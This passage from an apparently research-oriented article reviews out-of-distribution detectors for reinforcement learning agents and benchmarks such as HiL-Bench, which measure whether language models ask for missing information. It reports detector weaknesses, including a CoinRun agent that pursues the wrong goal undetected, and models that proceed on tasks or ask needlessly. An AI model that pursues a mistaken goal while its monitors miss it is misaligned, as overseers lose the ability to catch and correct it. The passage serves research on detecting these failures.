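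Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that such tests rely too much on noise that is independent at each step. A smudge on a robot's camera causes a similar error in one image after another. They therefore generate noise in which each value depends on an earlier one, for example

Yₜ = φ · Yₜ₋₁ + εₜ

where εₜ is new random noise and φ controls how much of the previous error remains. They report that the leading detectors failed to identify such noise. Their own method, DEXTER, detected it reliably by looking for patterns over many steps.

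*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight detectors on nine faults in LunarLander, a game in which an agent lands a spacecraft. Each fault began at step 166 of an episode of up to 500 steps. The paper calculates AUROC by comparing scores after the fault with scores from the same steps of fault-free runs. Delay is the average number of steps from the fault to the first alarm, and a run with no alarm counts as 334 steps.

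| Detector | AUROC | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error of a dynamics model | 0.874 | 271.9 |
| Patterns over several steps | 0.839 | 49.2 |
| Disagreement within an ensemble | 0.720 | 131.6 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 108.9 |

The detector with the highest AUROC was also the slowest of the eight to raise an alarm. It predicts the next state from the current state and action, and raises an alarm only when its error exceeds the largest error in held-out normal data. Its error was usually higher on faulty steps than on normal ones, but stayed below that threshold for most of the episode. A high AUROC therefore doesn't mean an alarm will come in time.

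Matching the time steps also affected the results. One detector had an AUROC of 0.901 when the researchers compared steps before and after the fault, but 0.539 in the matched comparison. Its score tended to rise late in an episode even when nothing was wrong.

Detection performance varied widely with the type of fault. The best detector for sensor noise had an AUROC of 0.999, but no detector exceeded 0.636 for a fault that changed the spacecraft's movement only when the main engine fired. These results cover one game and one trained policy. Mittag and colleagues also do not measure how much return an alarm could save, so a fault that ruins the landing counts the same as a harmless one.

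Good results on benchmarks that test for sensor faults and changes in physics are weak evidence that a detector would catch an agent with the wrong goal. Moving the coin causes neither, so a dynamics model could predict every jump correctly while the character ran past the coin.

### When language models ask

Recent benchmarks test whether language models ask for missing information. This is a different problem from distribution shift, but in both cases a model can continue confidently when it should stop. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) adds three to five gaps, such as a missing value or two contradictory instructions, to each of 300 programming and database tasks. Many of the gaps become apparent only after the model starts work. The model can ask questions through a tool, and another language model supplies the missing information if the question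 concerns one of the gaps.

The table gives results for the database tasks. Models had three attempts at each task. Recall is the share of gaps that the models resolved by asking, and precision is the share of their questions that were relevant.

| Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
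| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |

On the programming tasks, no model solved more than 9.4% when it had to ask. These rates are low partly because a model has to resolve every gap to pass. A model with an independent 61% chance of resolving each of four gaps would resolve all four in about 14% of attempts.

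HiL-Bench combines recall and precision in a score called Ask-F1:

2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

A model that resolves four of five gaps but asks 50 questions, only four of them relevant, has a recall of 80%, a precision of 8% and an Ask-F1 of 14.5%. Ask-F1 penalizes indiscriminate asking but gives every gap the same weight. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) instead calculates how much each missing fact could change the best decision, and scores the final plan by its regret. This is closer to measuring an agent's return, because a question about an unimportant detail has little value even if it is relevant.

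Models can also ask for help when they should not. In *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026), models choose between answering a multiple-choice question themselves and consulting, for a fee in points, an expert whose accuracy they know. If the expert is right 80% of the time, the fee is 0.1 points and the penalty for waiting is 0.2, consulting earns 0.5 points on average, so a model should ask only if its own chance of being right is below 50%. According to the title, models sometimes ask even when doing so is certain to lose points.

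Training can improve a model's timing in asking questions. HiL-Bench trained a 32-billion-parameter model using reinforcement learning, with a reward based on Ask-F1. The model asked better questions and solved more tasks, and the gains carried over between programming and database work. However, people had inserted and labeled the gaps in the training tasks, so the reward could reflect whether a question was useful. An agent trained on ordinary CoinRun levels gets no such feedback about a moved coin.
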